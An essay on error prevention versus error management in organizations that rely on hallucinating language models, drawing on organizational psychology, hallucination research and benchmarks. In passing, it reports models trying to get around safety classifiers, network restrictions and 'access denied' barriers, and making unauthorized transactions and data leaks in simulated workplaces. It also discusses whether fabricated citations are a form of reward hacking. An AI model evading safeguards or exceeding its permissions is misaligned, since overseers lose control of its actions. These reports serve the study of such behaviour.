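# Error management and error prevention in organizations that use fallible AI

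## Errors, their consequences, and the two strategies

Error prevention and error management are two strategies organizations use to deal with mistakes at work. Error prevention aims to avoid bad consequences by stopping errors from occurring. Error management is based on the assumption that some errors will occur despite precautions, and aims to detect them quickly, limit the damage and learn from them. Organizational psychologists, notably Michael Frese, have worked on the distinction since the early 1990s, almost entirely by studying people. The distinction has become practically important again because organizations now rely on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. These models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, and no developer has yet eliminated such errors.

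### An invented source

Suppose a consultant is writing a report for a hospital on whether monitoring heart patients at home reduces readmissions. She asks a model for five published studies. Four are real, but the fifth is made up, although it has a plausible title, a real journal and the name of a cardiologist who works on the subject. She pastes all five into the report, a colleague reads the draft for style, and the report goes to the hospital.

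She could have prevented this by searching a medical database herself, or by using a model that looks references up instead of producing them from memory. The model could have listed only four studies. She could also have looked up each title before pasting it into the draft, and after that the colleague could still have caught the reference by trying to open it. After delivery, the firm can no longer prevent this error, but it can tell the client, work out which conclusions relied on the missing study, and send a corrected version. It can also find out how the reference got through and make a change to stop the next one.

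A glance at the page would probably not have helped, because invented references often combine real author names with fictitious titles. Walters and Wilder found this in 2023, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts.

### Error, violation, failure

Van Dyck, Frese and colleagues (2005), in *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance*, define errors as unintended deviations from goals, standards, a code of behavior or the truth. Because they were interested in what people do at work, they narrow this to deviations from a plan or goal and wrong actions that come from a lack of knowledge. The consultant made an error under both definitions, because she meant to cite five real studies and cited only four.

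An error is unintended, unlike a violation, which is a deliberate departure from a rule or required practice, even when the person intends no harm. *A New Look at Errors*, a chapter in a 2011 volume edited by David Hofmann and Michael Frese, gives the example of a driver who speeds to catch a flight and crashes. The driver chose to speed but did not intend the crash and thought it unlikely. Similarly, if the firm requires its staff to open every reference before delivery and the consultant skips this step to meet a deadline, she commits a violation, but she did not intend the false reference in the report.

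In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers claimed that they always verify AI-generated citations and 42% copied reference entries without checking them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% did both. Some of them may not have been fully truthful. Others may skip the check out of habit without noticing, and it is not obvious which of the two terms fits a habit.

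An error is distinct from its consequences. Lei, Naveh and Novikov, whose 2016 review of some sixty-five studies is the subject of Psych Safety's *Errors in Organizations*, use "failure" only for a bad outcome, which an error may or may not cause. The hospital might cancel a program because of the invented study, or nobody might read the footnote. Consequences can also be good, since the firm may discover through this error that nobody has been opening the references.

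A latent failure, a term from the psychologist James Reason, is an error or weak condition that goes unnoticed in a system until something causes it to do harm. Despite the name, it is not yet a failure in the sense just given. The report may lie in the hospital's files for a year, until a manager copies its evidence into a funding application and a reviewer looks for the study. Van Dyck and colleagues call the time between an error and its detection crucial because errors that stay hidden do more harm than errors found quickly.

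### The two strategies

Van Dyck and colleagues give three examples of measures that limit the consequences of an error without making the error itself less likely. The undo function in software reverses a wrong command. The containment building around a nuclear reactor keeps the effects of an accident inside. In a cockpit, crew members cross-check one another's actions so that one pilot can catch the other's error before it has consequences.

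They argue against relying on prevention alone because people make errors for the same reason that they are quick and useful in uncertain situations, so nobody can remove the errors and keep those strengths. They recommend both error prevention and error management, which overlap in what they call secondary error prevention, the use of a past error to stop the same error from recurring. The consulting firm would be doing this if it responded to its embarrassment by having someone open every reference in every report.

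The argument also applies to the culture of whole organizations. In an error-management culture, people commonly talk about errors, share knowledge of them, help one another, and detect and correct errors quickly. In an error-aversion culture, people commonly feel strain over errors and cover them up. A related concept, psychological safety, is the belief within a team that members can admit mistakes or raise doubts without being punished or humiliated.

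The argument about limiting damage carries over well to cases where a model supplied the falsehood, because an undo function restores a spoiled document no matter who or what spoiled it, and a corrected report helps the hospital just as much. The argument about culture is less certain to carry over, because it depends on people fearing blame for what they did. Someone who has passed on a model's false statement may feel less responsible for it, or may not feel they made a mistake at all.

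Error management takes a great deal of work, though it is easy to confuse with indifference to errors. Van Dyck and colleagues compare it to stress management, which leaves the source of stress alone and works on how people respond. A firm that does nothing about the fifth study because "models do that" is tolerating errors without managing them, since nobody has told the client, corrected the report or changed a procedure.

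"Error management theory" is also the name of a theory in evolutionary psychology, which holds that when people are uncertain, they lean toward whichever mistake, a false positive or a false negative, would have done their ancestors less harm. *I Can't Take This Anymore!*, a survey of 331 people in the United States about their tolerance of AI's false outputs, builds on this theory but describes it as organizational psychology. It found that conscientious people were less tolerant of false outputs and agreeable people were more tolerant. Because the survey measured individuals' willingness to accept such outputs, it provides no evidence on whether organizations do better by finding and repairing errors after the fact.

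### Whose error is a hallucination?

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI model presents as fact. It fits a loose reading of the definition of error because it deviates from the truth. Computer scientists use "error" in this sense, and "the model's error" is convenient shorthand for a false output.

The psychologists' definition also requires an intention. A deviation is unintended only if somebody intended something else, and the studies behind the two strategies concern people with plans. Whether a model intends anything is a hard question, but a consulting firm doesn't need to answer it. Lei, Naveh and Novikov distinguish errors from risks, by which they mean hazards in the environment, and a false output such as the invented study fits their description of a risk. The firm can expect a certain number of false outputs without knowing where the next one will be, and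 they have no consequences until somebody relies on them. The error is the consultant's unintended acceptance of the study as real.

Whether a check counts as prevention or management depends on what counts as the error. If the false output were itself the error, looking up the title before pasting it would be error management, because the error would already have happened. If the output is a hazard instead, the user's look-up is prevention, because it keeps her from accepting a falsehood, and the colleague's later check is management. People who argue about whether firms should "prevent or manage AI errors" can therefore be recommending the same check under different names.

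It also helps to show which research applies. Accepting a false statement is an ordinary human error with a new cause, so studies of how people report, hide and discuss their errors should apply fairly directly. They apply poorly to the model's output, because promising not to punish a model does not make it more likely to disclose errors. Calling the acceptance a human error does not put all the blame on the consultant. Lei, Naveh and Novikov sort errors into individual, team and organizational ones, and a manager who allowed an afternoon for a week's reading, or chose a tool that cannot search, is partly responsible for this one.

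The account is harder to apply when nobody checks the output before it is used. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, finds the sources, drafts the report and e-mails it to the hospital. Nobody looked at the fifth study and accepted it. Someone decided earlier that this kind of work could go out unread, and in effect accepted every output in advance. If that person misjudged how often the agent invents things, the misjudgment is the error. If the firm knew the risk and accepted it, there may be no error in the psychologists' sense, only a hazard that reached the client. Either way, unless someone built in a check like the colleague's, the first person to read the reference works at the hospital. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes a similar complaint about the usual advice to keep "a human in the loop", because with autonomous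 agents it is becoming unclear what the loop is.

Agents also do things that would count as violations in an employee. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that it caught Claude Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task. It found such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. These attempts are a different problem from false statements, and checking references will not find them.

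### Why models still hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation, which has two parts, one for each stage of training. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can do the first can serve as a judge, if one counts as "valid" every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They then prove that the producer must err at least about twice as often as the judge:

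error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text. Both corrections are often small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. So where the text has no pattern that separates true statements from false ones, a pretrained model will produce falsehoods, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Birthdays have no such pattern, unlike spelling, and the details of an obscure cardiology paper are more like birthdays. The authors also derive a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

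Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is still avoidable, because a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Later training moves models in that direction to some extent, and the second part of the argument explains why it doesn't move them further. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance.

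The same four researchers returned to this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They had four leading models of the time answer 4,326 factual questions twice each, and kept an answer only when the same model judged its two attempts consistent. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did right ones, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would have rejected the improvement. They propose stating the scoring in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%, and a model can decide whether to answer accordingly.

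One limitation of the theory is how it defines truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 paper generalizes, a fact is whatever the source documents contain. By that standard, a model hallucinates if it states a truth missing from its training text, but not if it repeats a falsehood found there. The later papers avoid this problem by assuming that the training text has no errors. The consultant's model was trained on text that did contain errors, so the theory covers only part of the risk she faces.

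The other test is an experiment, reported in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, in which Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some fresh from pretraining and some with later training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the freshly pretrained models to 56.7% in those with later training. When the prompt asked for citations, fabrication rose sharply in the fully trained models and fell in the others, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. This fits the idea that later training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted the largest rise where fabrication is most tempting, and the results did not show this. Simple obedience to the request could also explain the results, and Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Under either explanation, a consultant who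 asks for sources raises the risk of fabrication, at least with models of this kind, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### How often they do it

Error rates have fallen considerably on some tests. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored barely above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a version without the questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

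The same page also lists a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57% (12 out of 21), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third lowest, 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still do well on this measure by declining often. Even strong models lose some correct answers by declining. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and, as a result, gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

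In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a test that is closer to the consultant's request. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. The five models released in 2026, the latest in May, named a nonexistent paper in 35.3% of their responses. Across all 26 models, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined about half the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented. The most accurate model got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses, and the failures were often real papers listed with invented coauthors.

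Walters and Wilder found that GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in 2023, half the rate of the 2026 models. The tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't show that models have got worse. GPT-4 was writing short literature reviews and could cite whatever it knew best on the topic, while the newer models had to find a reference for one particular sentence. Web search would also change the figures. A consultant who gives the model a document and asks questions about it runs a different risk, which is that the answers may not match what the document says. Vectara keeps a separate leaderboard for this kind of factual consistency.

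The harm done by a false statement varies too. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs, otherwise perfect work gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination, and a hospital might well treat its report the same way. If each reference independently had a 4% chance of being invented, a report with twenty references would have about a 56% chance of containing at least one invented reference.

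## The case for preventing AI errors

Philip Crosby, an American quality manager, made the purest case for prevention. His "zero defects" program spread through industry from the 1960s. A manager who learns that every second report may contain an invented reference could plan for corrections, but Crosby would have asked why the firm tolerated a 4% error rate. Lawmakers and AI developers have since added their own arguments for prevention.

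### Zero defects

Crosby ran quality control for the Pershing missile at the Martin Company's plant in Orlando. Aircraft makers in the Second World War had tolerated minor defects because mechanics could fix them during routine maintenance. Lockheed Martin's *Zero Defects* (2018) points out that a rocket never comes back for maintenance, so even one defect could be too many. The article credits Crosby's standards with cutting the missile program's rejection rate by 25% and its scrap costs by 30%.

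Philip Crosby summed up his doctrine in four "absolutes". Quality means conformance to stated requirements. A company achieves it through prevention rather than inspection and repair. The performance standard is zero defects. Managers measure quality by the price of nonconformance, which is everything the company spends because it did something wrong. In the IndustryWeek interview *Philip Crosby*, he compares prevention to vaccination, which removes the need to build "the world's largest smallpox hospital".

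Critics found it hardest to accept Crosby's claim that error is not inevitable. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *He thought he was wrong once, but he was mistaken*, he held in 1987 that people with proper training, information and support do not make mistakes. He granted that mistakes happen, but thought managers cause them by planning for them. In his view, a factory that accepts a 2% defect rate will produce defective goods. W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran, who had taught statistical quality control to the Japanese, disdained his approach. The evidence for it is mostly clients' results. The chip maker Mostek, for instance, saved $40 million, but a before-and-after figure can't show how much of that came from Crosby's system.

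The claim does not literally apply to a language model, which won't get careless because a manager expects it to err. It applies better to the people who build and buy models. Crosby insisted that workers do what management asks of them, and Kalai and colleagues similarly explain that models guess because developers' tests reward guessing. A firm also sets its own standard when it decides how accurate a model must be before staff may use it.

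### Accuracy as a legal requirement

The European Union's AI Act makes that decision a legal duty for some systems. Its article on accuracy, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must also state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

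The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed their deadline for working out what the requirements mean in practice. Parliament voted for the delay in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

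Crosby would probably have disliked the word "appropriate", which closely resembles an acceptable defect level. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans, so even this accuracy rule goes beyond prevention. The rule would probably not cover a consultant who uses a general chatbot to look for references.

### Harm that nobody can undo, and the cost of repair

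The doctrine and the law both assume that some harm is irreversible, that repair usually costs more than prevention, and that later checks miss some errors. Developers have more recently added the premise that they can lower a model's error rate for all its users at once.

Some errors cause harm that can't be reversed, which is the argument for preventing them in rocket launches. The argument applies directly to AI, because a leaked patient file can't be recalled whether a person or a model sent it. It matters most with agents, which can send, buy and delete things. However, it supports preventing the harm, and a reactor's containment building can do that without preventing the error. It also helps only when people can tell in advance which errors they won't be able to reverse, and an error in a footnote of a hospital report doesn't look like one of them.

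Crosby told IndustryWeek that a well-run program could gain a company something like 20% to 25% of its revenues, though he sold the training and had in mind factories with scrap and rework. For the consulting firm, looking up one reference costs less than losing a client. But the firm has to pay to look up every reference, and it pays for repair only when one turns out to be false. Whether prevention costs less overall depends on the error rate and the damage, so the claim that it usually does is a guess until someone estimates both.

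### One change for every user

The newest premise is that a developer who improves a model can change it for millions of users on the same day. This weakens the original argument against relying on prevention, which concerned human errors. Van Dyck and colleagues see those errors as a consequence of human speed. Crosby had to train more than 50,000 executives at his college, and every new employee still arrived with the ordinary human weaknesses.

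There is good evidence that developers are preventing AI errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models on real requests. It reports that 12.7% of claims made by o3, an older reasoning model, were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 22.0% to 4.8%, while the average number of correct claims per response fell only slightly, from 7.7 to 7.2.

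Later models have made fewer errors without giving fewer correct answers. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and about 24% wrong. Its successor, Fable 5.2, got 79% right and 12% wrong on a harder version of the test. It would be hard to explain why both figures improved if a model's errors were simply the reverse side of its strengths, as van Dyck and colleagues say of people.

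Their argument that removing errors has drawbacks therefore looks much weaker for models, though their argument that removing every error is impossible still stands. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on a trade-off that resembles the human one. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This result does not establish how close to zero a useful model's error rate can get.

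It is also hard to know how far the rate has fallen. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test items. Astra did far better than Sol in both versions, so the rate fairly clearly fell, but a firm still can't treat either number as the error rate for its own work.

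A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Cabanis-Brewin (1997), in *I'm the guru who was wrong*, supports Crosby's case by calculating that 99.9% accuracy would mean, among other things, 22,000 checks an hour deducted from the wrong bank accounts. Similarly, if an AI model's error rate falls by two thirds while a firm triples its use of the model, the firm receives as many false statements as before.

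Central control can also increase errors across a whole organization at once. A firm that switched to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for instance, would have got that model's extra wrong answers in every department. Two colleagues who consult the same model may receive the same false answer and take the agreement for confirmation. Crosby said, "Quality starts to go to hell when you delegate it," but the consulting firm has to leave training to the developer and can only choose a model.

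### Grounding answers in documents

A firm can take some preventive measures itself. One is grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. The model can then draw the details of a study from those passages instead of producing them from memory.

Giving models a search tool works very well against invented sources. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked the sections they cited against the statute book. Without a search tool, the models produced 19,815 invented citations, of which 16,209 named laws that are not in the book. With the tool, the 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Several small models that rarely or never called the tool still invented up to 23.8% of their citations, so a firm needs to make sure the model runs the search.

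An AI may cite a real source that does not support its claim. In a test on 40 medical questions, *Med-V1* (2026) had GPT-5 cite articles by their identification numbers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Among claims whose number matched a real article, 85.7% had no support in that article. Checking only that the articles existed would not have caught these errors.

Search reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 difficult questions about law, research, medicine and code, with follow-ups over several turns, and checked whether the cited material supported the answers. The best combination tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so the figure may well be lower now.

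*SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, explains why errors persist. A retrieved passage can be on topic without containing the answer, two documents can contradict each other, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. In agents, a false statement at one step can also shape the next search, and the results can make the statement look better supported.

### Declining to answer

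Developers can train a model to decline to answer when its chance of being right is too low, and users can ask for this in the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats abstaining as a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon illustrates how avoiding wrong answers can mean leaving many questions unanswered. Its 4% hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test means that it answers at most 4% of all questions incorrectly. But it is not among the top three on the net score, where third place stands at 64. With so few wrong answers, it can only have missed that mark by leaving about a third or more of the questions unanswered or partly answered, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2.

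When the tool declines to answer, the consultant has to search the medical database herself, which is a minor inconvenience if she has time and a serious one if she bought the tool to avoid such searches. Abstention also helps only with errors that come with some sign of doubt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a confident answer can be wrong, for instance when a model repeats a common misconception from its training text.

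### Restricting what a model may do

An organization can let a model draft a payment but require a person to approve it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of a rule of this kind, which tells an agent when to stop and ask, for example before making a purchase. The test took place in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions designed to cause the agents to make mistakes.

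| Share of runs with an unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome, without the rule | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unwanted outcome, with the rule | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the rule | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the rule | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The rule helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little. Astra without the rule did better than Sol with it, which supports putting effort into improving the model instead. Data leaks by Astra did not fall (4.3% without the rule and 4.5% with it). Every pause also delays the work until somebody answers.

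The effectiveness of restrictions also depends on whether the model complies with them. In another OpenAI test, agents encountered a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it normally adds, and most of the situations were low-stakes.

These figures are about unwanted actions and apply only loosely to false statements. An approval rule would have stopped an agent from e-mailing the hospital report by itself, but the invented study would still have gone out if the person approving the e-mail hadn't checked the references.

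### Automatic checks before release

A firm can also have software check an output before anyone relies on it. The simplest check is whether a cited web address works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a small program that requests each address and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If the program finds a copy, the page has probably gone offline. Otherwise, it probably never existed.

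Three models used the program to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, but most of a sample worked when the researchers opened them in a real browser. A much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged for as many as 14 rounds of correction.

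Checking what an answer says is much harder. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a system that does this. One model answers a question from memory, and the system splits the answer into individual claims. It retrieves the relevant guideline passages for each claim, a second model judges whether the passages contradict it, and the system rewrites the contradicted claims. The researchers ran 160 questions through the system three times, under four search settings, then checked by hand all 606 claims flagged on the first pass.

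The system reportedly cut genuine errors in the final answers roughly tenfold, to 1.7%, and the whole project cost only $51.82. But fewer than half of the flagged claims (284 of 606) were hallucinations. In 235 cases the checker was wrong, and most of the remaining flags came from differences between sources or guideline versions. The rewriting step had introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers.

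The checker also missed many hallucinations. A single run caught 36–41% of the known ones, and three runs together caught 71–80%. When a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the system's verdicts, the estimated share of missed errors was 3.2%, with a margin from 0.7% to 6.7%. The 1.7% is therefore probably a lower bound. The preventers' premise that later checks miss errors also applies to human reviewers and to early checks.

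A firm must then decide what to do with a claim that fails a check. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares deleting such claims with rewriting them. Deletion leaves fewer hallucinations but also removes good material, for example when one sentence combines an unsupported date with a supported fact. Rewriting keeps more, but what it keeps is sometimes useless. One method replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu. The measured benefit also depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Rewriting lowered the rate of hallucinatory answers by 28.4 percentage points with one judge, 20.9 with another and 1.5 with a third.

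### The errors that get through

All these measures leave some errors, and van Dyck and colleagues argue that an organization that relies on prevention alone cannot deal with them adequately. Suppose the consulting firm cuts its rate of invented references from 4% to 0.1%. About one in fifty reports with twenty references would then contain an invented one. By the time one appears, the staff may have stopped checking for them, and nobody may know who is supposed to call the client.

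They also argue that fewer errors mean fewer chances to learn. Successful firms make fewer errors, pay less attention to them and receive less of the negative feedback they could learn from, which may help to explain why success sometimes leads to decline. This argument concerns human organizations. People probably also pay less attention to a model's errors as those errors become rare, but this is an inference.

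Another objection is that managers hear about fewer errors when a firm tolerates none. *Error reframing*, Cusin and Goujon-Belghit's study of a French insurer that gave its employees a formal "right to error", reviews earlier research finding that employees who expect punishment hide their mistakes to save face, so managers know less about what goes wrong. The consultant might likewise keep quiet about pasting in a reference without reading it, although she may also find it easier to blame the model.

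Crosby could reply that this describes bad management. He held managers responsible for defects, and a company cannot calculate its price of nonconformance unless people report what went wrong. That is a fair defense of his doctrine, but employees respond to how their own manager treats them, and a slogan of zero defects may not encourage them to admit mistakes.

Advocates of prevention have a better answer on learning, because a developer can learn from errors that happened elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, tests new models on conversations in which users reported a factual error, to see whether the models repeat it. This tests secondary error prevention for every customer, including firms that never saw the original error.

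The consulting firm can also produce errors on purpose. Van Dyck and colleagues doubt that people learn much from hypothetical errors, which are artificial and have no real consequences. The firm can rerun last year's requests for references through its model and count the false references before any client sees them. These errors are real and so much less artificial, but they harm nobody, so the staff get no practice in telling a hospital that part of its evidence doesn't exist. Someone who favors prevention can plan for that conversation too, but such a plan is already error management.

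## The case for managing errors after they occur

The case for error management began with office software. In 1991 Michael Frese published a conference chapter, "Error management or error prevention", on how software designers can deal with users' mistakes. A designer can prevent errors by making a wrong command harder to give, or manage them by making its effects easy to notice and reverse. Frese and others later extended the argument to whole organizations, and engineers who run large online services separately arrived at much the same strategy.

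### From software users to organizations

In *Error handling in office work with computers*, Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993) observed 198 clerical employees in Germany and classified 1,155 of their errors. Most of the work was routine, yet the employees spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors. They turned to a colleague, a manual or some other source of help for more than 11% of the errors. Losing this much time is a reason to make recovery easier, though it could equally be a reason to prevent more errors.

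Other software design researchers soon took a similar view. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, accept that nobody can design a system in which people make no errors, and want designers to make errors rarer and easier to detect and recover from. Psychologists also tried letting trainees make errors. They began with a very small experiment, *Errors in training computer skills* (1991), and later ran enough others for Keith and Frese to publish a meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*.

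Van Dyck and colleagues extended error management from individuals to organizations by treating it as a culture, something the members of a firm practice together. Researchers also began to make stronger claims for it. Frese and Keith wrote in a 2015 review, quoted in Horvath's *Learning from Errors and Error Management Culture in Teams* (2020), that errors are "fundamental for human development and organizations". This goes well beyond the argument that users need an undo button because they will sometimes press the wrong key. One can accept that a firm needs a way to recover from errors and still doubt that it benefits from them.

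### From open talk to smaller damage

Van Dyck and colleagues consider communication about errors probably the most important practice in an error-management culture. People are reluctant to talk about their errors because mistakes look obvious in hindsight, and others tend to blame the person's character or ability rather than the circumstances. Firms therefore have to encourage people to discuss errors. One American consulting firm throws a party whenever a project fails, and the head of a large German company keeps a "golden book" of errors.

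Talking about errors is supposed to build shared knowledge of "error traps", the situations in which people tend to go wrong. If the consultant tells her colleagues about the invented cardiology study, they learn that the model is unreliable for this kind of request. Talking may be more useful for AI errors than for human errors, because colleagues who use the same model face the same trap, while employees often have different weak spots. But their knowledge may be out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model.

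Shared knowledge of who is doing risky work should then let colleagues help. How well this works depends on how the firm divides the work. Bell and Kozlowski (2011) argue in *Collective Failure* that team members find it harder to catch one another's errors when they work separately and combine the pieces at the end. The consulting firm works this way, so the colleague who reads the draft for style never saw the search for studies and has little reason to doubt any of the studies.

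When people talk more and help each other more, they should also detect errors sooner. But noticing an error is not enough if the person says nothing. Bell and Kozlowski describe a Southwest Airlines flight that ran off the end of a runway in California in 2000. The first officer knew that the approach was wrong but kept quiet because he believed the captain was correcting it. In Global Network Perspectives' *What Can Aviation Teach Business About Managing Errors?*, the management professor Jan Hagen says that employees most often stay silent because they are not sure there is an error. AI hallucinations probably add to this uncertainty, since they usually look just like correct answers.

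Early detection should keep the damage small. Hagen argues that plane crashes usually follow a series of uncorrected errors, and the crew cannot know whether an error is the first in the series or the fifth, so they should correct each one at once, however trivial it seems. The same reasoning applies when an AI agent builds each step on the results of the last, or when one employee copies a false figure from another's report.

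Correction can go wrong too. Bell and Kozlowski describe a 1994 China Airlines flight on which the first officer accidentally pressed the button that raises thrust for a climb. The crew's attempts to recover put the plane into a steep climb, and it stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Detecting an error helps only if somebody knows how to correct it. The cardiology system of Masimov and colleagues had the same weakness, since it added new errors while rewriting faulty claims.

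### Learning, initiative and innovation

The second part of the mechanism concerns the benefits of errors. Van Dyck and colleagues argue that employees can learn from each other's mistakes, and so avoid repeating them, only if they discuss them openly. People who do not expect blame should also take more initiative and experiment more, since anyone who tries something new will make some errors. Over time, this should improve the firm's products and procedures.

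Containing errors can make it harder to learn from them. Horvath gave people in Germany and the United States short descriptions of errors at work and varied the severity of the consequences. People reported learning more from errors with severe consequences, and remembered those errors better. A firm that catches every invented reference before delivery may therefore learn less from each one than a firm that has had to apologize to a hospital for one. Van Dyck and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to small errors and near misses, as aviation does. This seems like the right response, but it takes deliberate effort because near misses are easy to forget.

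The argument about learning needs some adjustment for AI. An employee may learn from a false output, but the model usually does not, because her correction is lost when the conversation ends unless the software stores it or the developer later trains on it. The firm therefore has to put what it learns into a checklist, a prompt or a test. The argument about initiative applies to AI more easily, since staff who expect to be held personally responsible for every false output may avoid the tool or use it without telling anyone.

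### What has been measured

Van Dyck and colleagues theorized these links but did not measure them. They found that culture and company performance were correlated, but they did not measure damage, learning or innovation. They also combined talk, help and quick correction into a single culture score, which cannot show whether one leads to another.

In *Inducing Error Management Culture*, Klamar, Horvath and colleagues (2022) tested part of the chain. They put strangers into 128 online teams of two or three and gave each team 20 minutes to devise a marketing plan in a chat room. Some teams wrote down that errors are positive and that people should discuss them openly. Others wrote down that they should avoid errors and make the plan as perfect as possible from the start.

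Teams given the error-management principles rated their culture higher than teams told to avoid errors. Teams with higher ratings exchanged more words, and teams that exchanged more words produced more and better ideas. The effect along this path was tiny, about 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.11. The culture rating did not significantly predict performance directly, nor did it in an earlier experiment in which 46 teams ranked survival equipment.

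This is weak support because the researchers counted all words, whether or not they related to errors, and they suspect that the ratings partly reflect compliance with the instructions. In fairness to the theory, a culture takes longer than 20 minutes to build. Horvath found a benefit in a creative task with 60 teams, but it lasted only in teams whose members agreed about what their culture was.

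### What a "high" score means

The standard questionnaire for error-management culture, which van Dyck and colleagues print in full, has 17 statements. Respondents rate how well each describes people in their organization, from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). The statements cover, for example, whether people analyze errors thoroughly, correct them right away, turn to colleagues when they can't fix them alone, and tell others so that nobody repeats them. One statement, about thinking how an error could have been avoided, appears twice in the printed list. It describes secondary error prevention, so the questionnaire also measures some prevention.

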